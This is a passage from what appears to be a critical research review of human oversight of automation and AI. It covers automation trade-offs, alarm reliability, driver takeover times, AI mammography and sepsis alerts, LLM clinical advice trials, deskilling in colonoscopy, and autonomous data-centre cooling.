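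The benefit in routine work is well supported. The decline in performance after a breakdown is less certain than Onnasch and colleagues suggest when they say that conventional wisdom has become "statistical wisdom". They tested only for a decline and got a p-value of 0.03. A two-sided test on the same nine values gives about 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.69 to +0.02. The evidence for a fall in workload is weaker still, since the published t-value corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.11. The ranking method also treats every non-significant difference as a tie, so a small experiment could easily miss a real decline.

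### The step from information to action

Onnasch and colleagues' best-known claim is that performance after a breakdown starts to suffer when automation goes from only analysing information to also selecting an action. They picked out six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation. With more automation, routine performance improved (tau = +0.68) and performance after a breakdown worsened (tau = −0.90), a nearly perfect trade-off. They suggest that choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation, much as people remember words better when they produce them than when they read them. They conclude that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if recovery matters.

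This boundary falls within decision support, not between decision support and autonomous control. Software that reports a probable brain haemorrhage is on one side, while software that recommends surgery is on the other, even though a surgeon still has to approve the operation. On this account, a person who only approves suggestions may already be losing the awareness needed to cope without them.

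The −0.90 is based on very little evidence. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both. Two of them also co-wrote the meta-analysis.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), one of the six studies, provides some independent support from the cockpit. In it, 27 pilots flew through simulated icing, some with a display that reported where ice was forming and others with one that told them what to do about it. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but pilots did worse with an inaccurate display than with none, especially when it gave instructions. However, the study tested wrong information, which is a different problem from automation that stops and hands back the work.

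Another simulator experiment, *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), compared manual operation with two kinds of automated targeting. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Under full automation, the computer also made that decision. Participants responded faster on a separate monitoring task under partial automation. This fits the idea that leaving people a decision keeps them engaged, although slower monitoring doesn't necessarily mean they would fail to recover control.

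Researchers disagree mainly about whether such results apply to real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that Onnasch and colleagues chose their studies reasonably, but they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can predict from their parts. They would rather derive design principles from observing complex systems. *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) defends the trade-off model and argues that simplifying some parts of it and elaborating others would partly answer the criticism that it is of little use in design.

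The meta-analysis can't settle this. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but only three of the experiments they analysed used experts. One experiment in the meta-analysis, on air traffic control (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005), shows no relation between the degree of automation and any of the six measures extracted. The nuclear simulator study also found no trade-off, but the reply to it argued that its automation never really failed. The evidence from realistic settings is therefore thin on both sides. A good replication would give experienced operators a machine-learned assistant for several weeks, then switch it off without warning.

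### Alarms that are often wrong

People who rely on an alarm don't have to watch all the time, but they have to decide whether to believe it. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had students perform a demanding manual task while alarms went off, and told them that 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms would be true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. Most of the rest responded to nearly all alarms or to almost none.

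This habit, known as probability matching, would be dangerous in a hospital. In the earlier example of a monitor with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, only 14% of the alerts were true. If staff responded to a random 14% of alerts, they would reach about two of the 16 ill patients whom the monitor had flagged. Nurses should do much better because they can usually glance at a patient before deciding. The students had no easy way to check, so their task was more like a pilot's response to a warning light than a nurse's response to an alert.

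Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 20 studies and estimated that warning systems with a reliability below about 70% left people worse off than no automation. This figure has become a popular rule of thumb, but it counts misses and false alarms together as errors. The monitor in the example is right in about 90% of its checks, yet most of its alerts are false. A hospital that relied on the 70% rule could therefore approve an alarm that its nurses soon learn to ignore.

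Frequent false alarms make operators slower to respond when the alarm sounds. Misses make them check the raw data more often while the alarm is silent, which helps them catch problems it fails to flag but takes attention from other work. Lowering an alarm's threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, so operators check the raw data less but respond to the alarm more slowly.

### Taking back control of a car

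Car researchers have studied takeover more than anyone else. A volunteer sits in a simulated self-driving car and does something else, such as playing a game on a tablet. A beep or a spoken message signals the volunteer to take over before the car reaches a hazard. The takeover time runs from that signal until the volunteer takes control, but laboratories differ on whether that means first touching the wheel or brake, or pressing a button.

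The choice matters a lot. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, cite earlier work that gives very different times for different steps:

| What the driver has done | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 seconds |
| Put hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals, and pressed a button to confirm | 7–8 seconds |
| Taken a first glance at the mirror and instruments | 12–15 seconds |
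| Regained stable control of the car (from a separate study) | About 40 seconds |

At 120 km/h, a car covers 500 metres in 15 seconds and more than a kilometre in 40. A driver who has officially taken back control can therefore travel a long way before driving normally.

Drivers react faster when they have less time to take over. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers given a five-second warning reacted and decided faster than those given seven seconds, but drove worse afterwards. Wiehr and colleagues cite a review of 25 studies in which drivers had 6.4 seconds on average to take over and reacted in about 3.0 seconds. The three-second average measures how quickly drivers can do something when they must, so a manufacturer who treated it as the time they need would set the warning far too late.

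Drivers under no time pressure take longer to take over. Eriksson, Petermeijer and Zimmer, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, put the difference at 2.1 to 3.5 seconds at the median, depending on what else the driver is doing. They also report that some drivers needed up to 15 seconds even in urgent scenarios. Averages are a poor basis for design here because the time condition for stepping in also has to hold for the minority of drivers who are very slow. If 5% of drivers took longer than the warning allowed, a fleet that issued 10,000 takeover requests a day would have 500 late takeovers a day.

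Doing other tasks makes the problem worse. A meta-analysis of 129 studies, which Wiehr and colleagues also cite, found that drivers took longer on average to take over when they were using a tablet or similar device. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that drivers who did other tasks had poorer situation awareness with automation than when driving manually, even with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed but leaves the driver to steer and watch the road. Highly automated driving also removes the need to watch the road, so drivers have more opportunity to do something else.

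The findings are less consistent for partial automation, where the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must keep watching. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some earlier experiments found unsuitable levels of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Studies of where drivers look also conflict, so it is risky to treat one simulator result as typical of all automated cars.

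### Which warnings help?

Wiehr and colleagues tested warnings directly. Bach and colleagues, who include this study in their review, describe an AI system that predicts when a handover will be necessary and explains why. The researchers scripted four simulator scenes to imitate what such a system might do, so the drivers never used a real one.

Twenty-three drivers, all in their twenties, played a number game on a tablet while the car drove towards a construction zone. In every condition, they heard a beep 15 seconds before the critical point. One condition had only the beep, one added an explanation after it, and the other two added either a general warning or an explanation 15 seconds before it. A typical explanation was that a car ahead kept changing lanes and its driver might be ill or drunk.

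Sixteen of the 23 drivers ranked the beep alone last, and none ranked it first. Thirteen preferred the early warning with an explanation. The early warning without an explanation was nearly as popular (average rank 1.87, compared with 1.70), and the difference wasn't significant. An explanation that came after the beep did much worse. One driver who had understood the beep said, "but then I forgot because the explanation distracted me". Drivers seem to have valued the extra time more than the explanation.

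These are preferences, and the published results contain no takeover times, so the experiment can't show that the favourite warning was the safest. Drivers felt more time pressure with the beep alone, but most workload ratings and all trust ratings were similar. The pandemic also stopped the study at fewer than half of the 48 planned drivers. The researchers cite better evidence for early warnings from other experiments, in which an early sound made drivers look at the road more before the handover and leave their other task sooner. In another experiment, early explanations of a suitable manoeuvre led to faster responses and left more time before a collision.

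A car can give an early warning only if it can detect the problem in advance. Wiehr and colleagues point out that a car in a city travels 300 to 800 metres in 30 seconds, and that no car can predict that far ahead that someone nearby will run a red light. A construction zone is on the map, so the car can warn the driver in good time. The emergencies that leave the driver the least time are also the hardest to warn about early, which is a good reason for the car to be able to stop safely on its own.

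### When control can pass in both directions

In these car experiments, the automation hands over control and the person has to accept it. Some robots let either the operator or the software take control, so the two can conflict over it. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) describes a controller that overrides the operator when it decides to switch, and proposes negotiation instead. An operator in the middle of a manoeuvre could refuse to give up control, and the software could insist on a handover in a critical situation. The software could also give the operator its reason for switching.

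Bach and colleagues' review includes an experiment in which Rothfuß and colleagues (2022) added this kind of negotiation to a robot's control switcher. They recorded ten operators' completion times, collisions and conflicts with the AI. These are objective measures of performance, but ten people are too few to show much about rare failures.

*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, 2022) takes a different approach to the same conflict. Its switcher estimates whether the operator is mentally available and what the operator is trying to do, then ranks these considerations by how critical they are before deciding whether the operator or the robot should drive. In a simulated disaster, it led to fewer collisions and fewer conflicts over control than an earlier switcher that lacked this information. This is encouraging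 because takeover-time studies ignore the danger that a request may reach somebody who can't respond. A car could use the same idea by stopping itself when the driver is asleep, instead of sounding an alert.

The two remaining car studies in the review did use learned components. In one, 11 drivers shared the steering with a system built on two neural networks, and the researchers measured how far the car strayed sideways and how abruptly the wheel turned. Shared steering avoids a sudden handover, but drivers may find it hard to tell which movements are their own.

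Another experiment tested whether models trained on brain activity, skin conductance and facial muscle signals could predict how much 25 people trusted an automated car. Participants used the automation much more when there was no risk than when the risk was high. This is sensible if the automation performs poorly in dangerous situations, but it also means people would drive by hand when driving is hardest, perhaps after long periods without practice.

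Experiments with cars and small robots are a poor guide to control rooms. According to Mussi and colleagues, railway staff often have minutes to respond to an accident and up to a few hours for smaller adjustments. Grid operators still search for solutions largely by hand and check them in simulations, with few automated assistants, so they are well practised at working without AI. An experiment that gave them an AI assistant and then removed it would probably underestimate the trouble their successors will have when they lose theirs.

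### Different weaknesses, different remedies

The experiments on advice measured what people do with an answer in front of them. Those on watching and takeover show that a person can also fail without ever considering the answer:

| Person's job | Typical failure in experiments | Remedy with some support |
|---|---|---|
| Judging advice | Following wrong advice or rejecting right advice | Feedback on results, possibly confidence displays |
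| Responding to alarms | Ignoring true alarms after many false ones | Fewer false alarms and a quick way to check |
| Watching automation | Not looking when it fails | Fewer other tasks and experience of failures |
| Taking over | Reacting quickly but driving badly | Earlier warning |

Feedback is the remedy that carries over best from vigilance experiments to AI advice. It prevented much of the decline in detection in Mackworth's experiment, and people who receive AI advice also seem to use it better when they learn whether they were right, though the evidence for that is weaker. Similarly, Bahner and colleagues (2008) found that people who experienced automation failures during training checked the automation more thoroughly afterwards, but they could still follow a wrong diagnosis. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues used training with failures, so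 the recovery problems they found may be partly avoidable.

Explanations are less useful to someone taking over from automation than to someone using it for advice. A doctor with ten minutes can check a cited passage, but a driver with ten seconds has to listen to the explanation instead of looking at the road. A doctor can also make a decision before seeing the advice, whereas a self-driving car has already acted. The closest equivalent is to leave the driver some decisions during normal operation. This reduces the routine benefit of automation, and it helps only if those are the decisions the driver will need to make when the automation stops.

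## Field studies of decision support and monitoring in use

Field studies follow doctors, nurses and engineers who use AI at work, where errors occur naturally and can hurt people. These studies are difficult mainly because nobody knows the right answer in most cases. For example, a woman with a clear mammogram doesn't have a biopsy to confirm it, so researchers have to wait for missed cancers to appear, ask other doctors for an opinion, or measure something easier than health outcomes.

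### Mammography screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence on decision support comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish randomised trial with 105,934 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, AI software first gave each mammogram a risk score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist then read those with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

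*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* puts the share of mammograms that went to a single reader at about 90%. For 1,000 mammograms, that means about 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, a 45% reduction, which is close to the 44% measured in the MASAI trial. MASAI therefore combined decision support with autonomous control. A radiologist still read every mammogram and made the decision, but the software removed the second reader without human approval.

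*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The detection rates in the first row come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of the woman's last screening.

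| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main aim was to check that AI-supported reading didn't increase the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI-supported reading narrowly met this limit. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes this result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the data are also compatible with an 18% increase, so they don't establish a reduction.

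The first two rows of the table show that radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 1.4 per 1,000. Some of the remaining extra cancers were probably ones that the next screening round would have caught, so these women got an earlier diagnosis. Some may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused trouble. Chance could also explain part of the gap.

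The higher sensitivity doesn't settle this, because finding a harmless tumour at screening raises sensitivity as much as finding a deadly one. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers (6.4 out of 7.95, or 80.5%). The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75, compared with 89), which is more encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report this difference only descriptively. None of the MASAI analyses measured deaths from breast cancer.

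A trial like this has a great advantage over the laboratory experiments because its results already include any harm from radiologists becoming careless when they saw a low risk score. But the trial can't separate the benefit of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images.

Large rollouts elsewhere had similar results. In Germany, a study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and radiologists recalled about the same share of women for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that screening programmes want such help because radiologists are scarce and each reads hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Neither study randomly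 assigned women to AI, so differences between the groups could account for some of the gains.

### Language-model advice in Kenya and Nigeria

A language model that advises on a patient with a fever has a harder job than an AI system that reads mammograms, because it usually has only what the clinician has typed, while a mammogram contains most of what a radiologist needs.

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years instead of completing a medical degree. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the record as the clinician fills it in. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow bell means there is advice the clinician may open. A red alert interrupts the visit. The clinician must read and acknowledge it before continuing, but may ignore the advice.

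Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the AI Consult tool. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, or about one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits. All but one of the researchers worked for the operator, Penda, or the vendor, OpenAI. The study found no significant difference in the share of patients who said they were not feeling better (3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without).

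Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a later randomised trial in the same network in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The team was led from outside Penda but included some Penda staff. It randomly gave 52 of 103 clinical officers access to AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of AI (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

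The raw figures slightly favour the control group and the adjusted ones favour AI, probably because the two groups were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% of those in the control group. If patients at such clinics were more likely to have a treatment failure anyway, the raw comparison would be biased against the AI. On the adjusted figures, the tool's plausible effect ranges from preventing 13 failures per 1,000 patients to causing one. Independent reviewers linked none of the 33 serious adverse events to the AI's advice, but a trial of this size could easily miss a rare harm.

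The records improved in the AI group, where expert reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and the treatment plan (1.71) appropriate. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the four cents per patient that the model cost to use. But there was no clear change in how often feverish patients got antibiotics, or in how clinicians managed high blood pressure.

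The trial also measured how clinicians responded to AI advice in ordinary work, which few studies have done. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs associated with red alerts and judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their decision unjustified in 716 cases. Taken at face value, these figures show that under-reliance was a much bigger problem than automation bias.

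That verdict depends on how well experts can judge a decision without meeting the patient, and a study in Nigeria raises doubts. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, had 21 community health workers in Kano examine 660 patients and write a care plan for each. A language model commented on the plan and the health worker could revise it. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. (A labelling error in the first weeks left 491 patients for these ratings.)

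Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly said that the feedback was helpful. Academic physicians who only read the notes also preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. With the model's advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more such tests for urinary infections and anaemia. They didn't detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

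The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient. Those about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the plan away from the physician's as towards it. The health workers followed roughly a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the useful ones, although they had been trained to treat the advice as possibly wrong. In terms of the joint-error model, they changed many answers but did not correct many more than they made wrong.

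Missing information explains only part of this. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms the physician had noted, its advice improved but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and the health workers said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. The Kenyan clinicians may well be better at judging advice. Still, experts who read notes may be measuring how well a clinician writes, which a language model is very good at improving.

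Both studies used models that are now old. Better models would probably give better advice, but they would still depend on somebody asking the patient the right questions.

### Does regular use weaken unaided skill?

Colonoscopy software highlights possible polyps in the live video for the doctor to inspect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which the software raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. This rate is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. The gain came mostly from small adenomas. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, the software also leads doctors to remove 11% to 39% more harmless polyps, and no randomised trial has yet shown that it reduces bowel cancer.

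Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied unaided colonoscopies by 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI arrived to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. If doctors had lost that much skill in three months, hospitals would need to think carefully about software failures and about doctors moving to clinics without AI.

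But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second (648 without AI and 734 with it), so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier. Since AI usually raises detection, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had also changed. According to a press release on Scimex, the researchers stressed the limits of an observational design.

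The study also can't distinguish lost skill from reduced effort. A doctor who is used to the highlights may search less actively on days without them, but recover after a week of unaided work. A doctor who has lost the ability to recognise a flat adenoma would need retraining. Researchers could test this by switching the software off for several weeks and tracking the detection rate.

Later evidence is more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* describes a prospective trial with 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 endoscopists. Among the seven inexperienced ones, a measure of polyp detection rose from 31.9% without AI to 39.5% with it, and was 36.3% when they went back to working without it. The first and last figures didn't differ significantly, so the trial showed neither deskilling nor lasting improvement. The six experienced endoscopists didn't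 improve significantly even with AI. They may have relied on it very little, which would have put them at less risk of deskilling than the Polish doctors.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* interprets another study, by Okumura and colleagues, as a sign that doctors learn from the software over time. Deskilling is plausible for the reasons Bainbridge gave. The Polish study justifies checking for it but doesn't establish that AI caused the decline.

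### Two sepsis alerts

Sepsis alerts are among the best-studied AI monitors. The software continually recalculates a hospital patient's risk score from vital signs, test results and other records. Two well-known evaluations had very different conclusions, partly because they addressed different questions.

Wong and colleagues (2021) examined a sepsis prediction model from Epic, whose electronic records many American hospitals use. They compared the model's scores with what happened to patients in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. The area under the curve was 0.63, meaning the model had a 63% chance of scoring a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would achieve 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83, and it is the only source for those figures.

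Adams and colleagues (2022) studied whether patients did better when staff responded quickly to alerts from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. In a companion paper, Henry and colleagues (2022) analysed how staff used the system.

| | Epic model | TREWS |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Researchers at a hospital that used it | Researchers who had helped develop it |
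| Share of sepsis cases flagged | 33% | 82% |
| Share of alerts that were right | 12% of flagged stays involved sepsis | Clinicians confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated |
| Response of staff to alerts | Not measured | Clinicians evaluated 89% of alerts |
| Deaths | Not measured | 3.3 percentage points lower after a prompt response |

TREWS looks far better, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the studies defined sepsis differently and a clinician who confirms an alert can be mistaken. One of the TREWS researchers had founded a company that sells the technology. An independent validation of TREWS at an outside hospital, using the Michigan study's definitions, would be much more useful than another comparison of published percentages.

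The result on deaths has a more serious weakness. Adams and colleagues studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotics, and compared those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. Clinicians probably confirm an alert faster when the sepsis is obvious or the ward is well staffed, and both could affect survival. The researchers adjusted for the patients' condition and severity, but they couldn't adjust for everything a clinician sees. The study had no group without the alert, so it is better evidence for responding quickly than for installing TREWS.

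### From the threshold to the treatment

The Michigan figures show how much work alerts create. With a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays over about 318 days. That is 22 patients a day, fewer than three of whom had sepsis. If a nurse needed ten minutes to check each patient, the checks would take more than three and a half hours a day.

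Many of the correct alerts would also have been redundant. The model flagged 843 patients who had sepsis, but only 183 of them had not received timely antibiotics. The alert could therefore have prompted earlier treatment in at most about one in 38 flagged stays, compared with the one in eight suggested by its positive predictive value. The model also missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, so it would not have prompted the nurse to check them.

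Of every 100 TREWS alerts, a physician or another senior clinician evaluated 89 and confirmed about 34. Among the 6,877 patients with sepsis in the analysis of deaths, clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 (61%). The software also flagged the other 39% in time, but clinicians did not confirm those alerts within three hours. After adjustment, patients whose alerts were confirmed within three hours got their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner at the median than other patients with sepsis.

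### Newer evaluations of hospital alerts

Kamran and colleagues (2024) examined how much of the Epic model's accuracy came from information recorded because doctors already suspected sepsis. Orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, for example, appear in the patient's record, where the model can use them. When the researchers excluded scores from after doctors had recognised the illness, the area under the curve fell to around 0.5, no better than guessing. A monitor that mostly detects doctors' existing suspicions can therefore appear accurate in a validation study without giving them any new information.

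Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients. Local training should help with differences between hospitals, but it also makes an evaluation at one hospital weak evidence about the version at another. Each hospital would need to check its own model, including how many septic patients it flags before treatment begins.

Studies of other alerts are more positive. After Boussina and colleagues (2024) introduced a learned model called COMPOSER in two San Diego emergency departments, the death rate among patients with sepsis was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected from the trend. This was a before-and-after study, so it shares some weaknesses with the colonoscopy study in Poland.

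The best evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives comes from conventional automation. Arabi and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with about 60,000 patients on 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia. The alert used a simple rule based on fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. After adjustment, deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower with the alert. If a rule this simple can reduce deaths, the response to an alert may matter more than the sophistication of the model. The simple alert also gives hospitals a fair baseline that a learned alert should have to beat.

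Alerts also seem to work well when they go to a team that is waiting for them. In a randomised trial at four American stroke centres (also covered in *Augmentation or erosion?*), software checked brain scans for blocked arteries and notified the stroke team by phone. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues (2023) found that patients reached clot removal about 11 minutes sooner. The stroke team already knew what to do with a true alert, whereas a sepsis alert often reaches a busy nurse or doctor who must first work out whether the patient is ill.

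### Turbines, aircraft and air traffic control

In energy and aviation, AI monitors often look for signs that a machine is about to fail. Staff usually have days or weeks to inspect the machine after an alert, which is longer than they have with sepsis. But the published evidence is much weaker, and a lot of it comes from companies with a reason to advertise success.

AVEVA, which sells monitoring software, has claimed that one early warning saved the American power company Duke Energy about $34 million. That figure doesn't show how many other warnings sent engineers to inspect healthy machines. Delta Air Lines has said that its maintenance-related cancellations fell from 5,600 in 2010 to 55 in 2018, and it attributes much of the drop to predicting faults. But an airline can also reduce cancellations by buying newer aircraft or keeping more spares.

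Gück, Roelofs and Faulstich (2024) complain that many publications on wind turbines present only a few cases in which fault detection worked. They released operating data from 36 turbines, with 44 periods that led up to a fault and 51 periods of normal operation, so that engineers can count false alerts as well as detected faults. The data can't show whether a maintenance crew would trust an alert and act on it.

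Monitoring of workers is at an early stage. Huber, Anzengruber-Tanase and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating User Safety Aspects of AI-Based Systems in Industrial Occupational Safety*, reviewed 20 papers on systems such as sensor-equipped shirts and protective gear for miners that measures gas, temperature and pulse. They say industry has made limited use of advanced AI beyond pilot projects. Their review covers systems that companies could use but does not establish how many injuries those systems prevent.

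One of the better field studies of how people respond to alerts comes from air traffic control, although the system was conventional automation rather than AI. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed 495 alerts that warned American controllers of a possible conflict between two aircraft. About 45% of the alerts were false. Controllers at the centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts overall, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored the true ones or responded more slowly. The controllers had often begun to change an aircraft's course before the alert.

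Unlike the students in the laboratory alarm experiment, the controllers could see the aircraft on a screen and had the skill to judge the danger themselves. A false alert rate that would make a hospital ward monitor useless may therefore be tolerable for them. But if automation took over more of their routine work, they might spot fewer conflicts before the alert.

There is hardly any comparable field evidence on machine-learning advisory tools for power grids, because grid operators still find most solutions by hand. A utility could gather some by recording what its operators planned to do before they saw the AI's suggestion, as researchers have done with doctors.

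### What oversight takes in practice

All of these systems rely on a person to check their output, and that person needs time to do so at the right moment. Penda first considered running AI Consult when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient and were uncomfortable taking them back. The final version checks each part of the record as soon as the clinician moves on to the next. Penda also chose a faster model over ones that reason for longer, because late advice was useless.

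Too many alerts would have used up the time gained by better timing. In early tests, red alerts appeared whenever a patient's history lacked some detail. These alerts were reasonable, but clinicians couldn't have dealt with all of them in a normal visit, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Another fault occurred when a clinician acknowledged a red alert, which triggered a check of an unfinished section and produced another red alert.

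Clinicians also needed encouragement to use the software. An earlier version gave advice only when they clicked a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits. Korom and colleagues report that the effect of the later version grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use it. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the first output was red fell from 45% to 35%, perhaps because they had learned to avoid the errors, or at least to fill in the fields that triggered alerts.

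In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinician describes referring a child to a specialist after a prompt from the AI. "That child would have just gone home," she says. The specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Stories like this illustrate how the tool is meant to work, but they can't be used to estimate how often it works that way.

Interviews and observation reveal work that trial results leave out. Elish and Watkins (2020) studied Sepsis Watch, a sepsis monitor at Duke University Hospital, in *Repairing Innovation*. The hospital assigned nurses from its rapid response team to watch the alerts and phone the doctor in the emergency department. Before calling, the nurses checked the patient's record for information that would help the doctor. They also had to find a good moment and choose their words carefully, because they were in effect questioning a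 doctor's judgment on the basis of a computer alert.

This arrangement gave each alert an owner, but the nurse who saw the alert couldn't order the treatment. An alert can therefore fail to lead to treatment even if the model is right and the nurse responds at once. A hospital that budgets only for the software will also miss the cost of the nurses, whose skill at persuading doctors was a large part of why the system worked.

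In interviews by Henry and colleagues, clinicians who used TREWS described it as a partner, not a replacement for their own judgment. They didn't need a deep understanding of machine learning to trust it; experience with the system and the support of respected colleagues mattered more. This is encouraging for training, but trust alone doesn't show that clinicians can oversee the system well. The Nigerian health workers also liked the advice they received, but they were poor at telling good advice from bad.

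People who do not treat patients also help oversee AI. For *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, Macrae (2024) interviewed 35 people who develop, manage, regulate or use AI in English healthcare. His framework for analysing the interviews includes "invisible automation", where an organisation has no good way of knowing what its automated systems are doing, and "learning lag", where it uses a system faster than it can learn from the surprises. Michigan's validation is a good example of how to address both, because the hospital's own researchers checked a vendor's model against their patients. Only six of the 35 interviewees were clinicians, while 17 were regulators or standard setters, so the study is less informative about how clinicians use AI during a busy shift.

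### What the studies measured and left out

| Role and setting | Measured | Left unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support in mammography | Cancers found, interval cancers, false positives, number of readings | Deaths, overdiagnosis, separate effects of risk scores and image marks |
| Decision support from language models | Quality of notes, agreement with physicians, test results, treatment failure within 14 days | Rare serious harms, effects over years |
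| Decision support in colonoscopy | Adenomas or polyps found with AI, and without it before and after exposure | Cancers prevented, whether any lost detection returns |
| Monitoring for sepsis | Accuracy, response of staff, time to antibiotics, deaths in some studies | Whether a learned alert saves more lives than a simple rule |
| Monitoring of machines and workers | Individual successes, mostly as companies report them; detection on recorded data | False alerts in daily use, ignored alerts, injuries prevented |
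| Monitoring of air traffic | False alerts, controllers' responses | Effects of learned systems, effects of less manual practice |

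## Operating records of autonomous systems

Several autonomous systems have run long enough to produce records of energy saved, patients diagnosed or miles driven. Most of these records come from the companies that built or bought the systems. They also cover performance only within tight limits, such as controlling two valves, diagnosing one disease or driving in a few cities, and provide little evidence of what would happen outside those limits.

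### From advice to control in Google's data centres

Computer servers produce a lot of heat and can shut down or suffer damage if their cooling fails. This rarely endangers people, so server cooling is a mild case of a safety-critical system. It is still an unusually useful case because Google used AI for cooling first as decision support and then as autonomous control.

Google's AI at first recommended settings for fans and other cooling equipment, and data centre managers decided whether to apply them. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), this saved around 40% of the energy used for cooling. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports operators' complaints that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. Google therefore let the AI change the settings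 itself. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and picks the combination that should save the most energy within safety limits.

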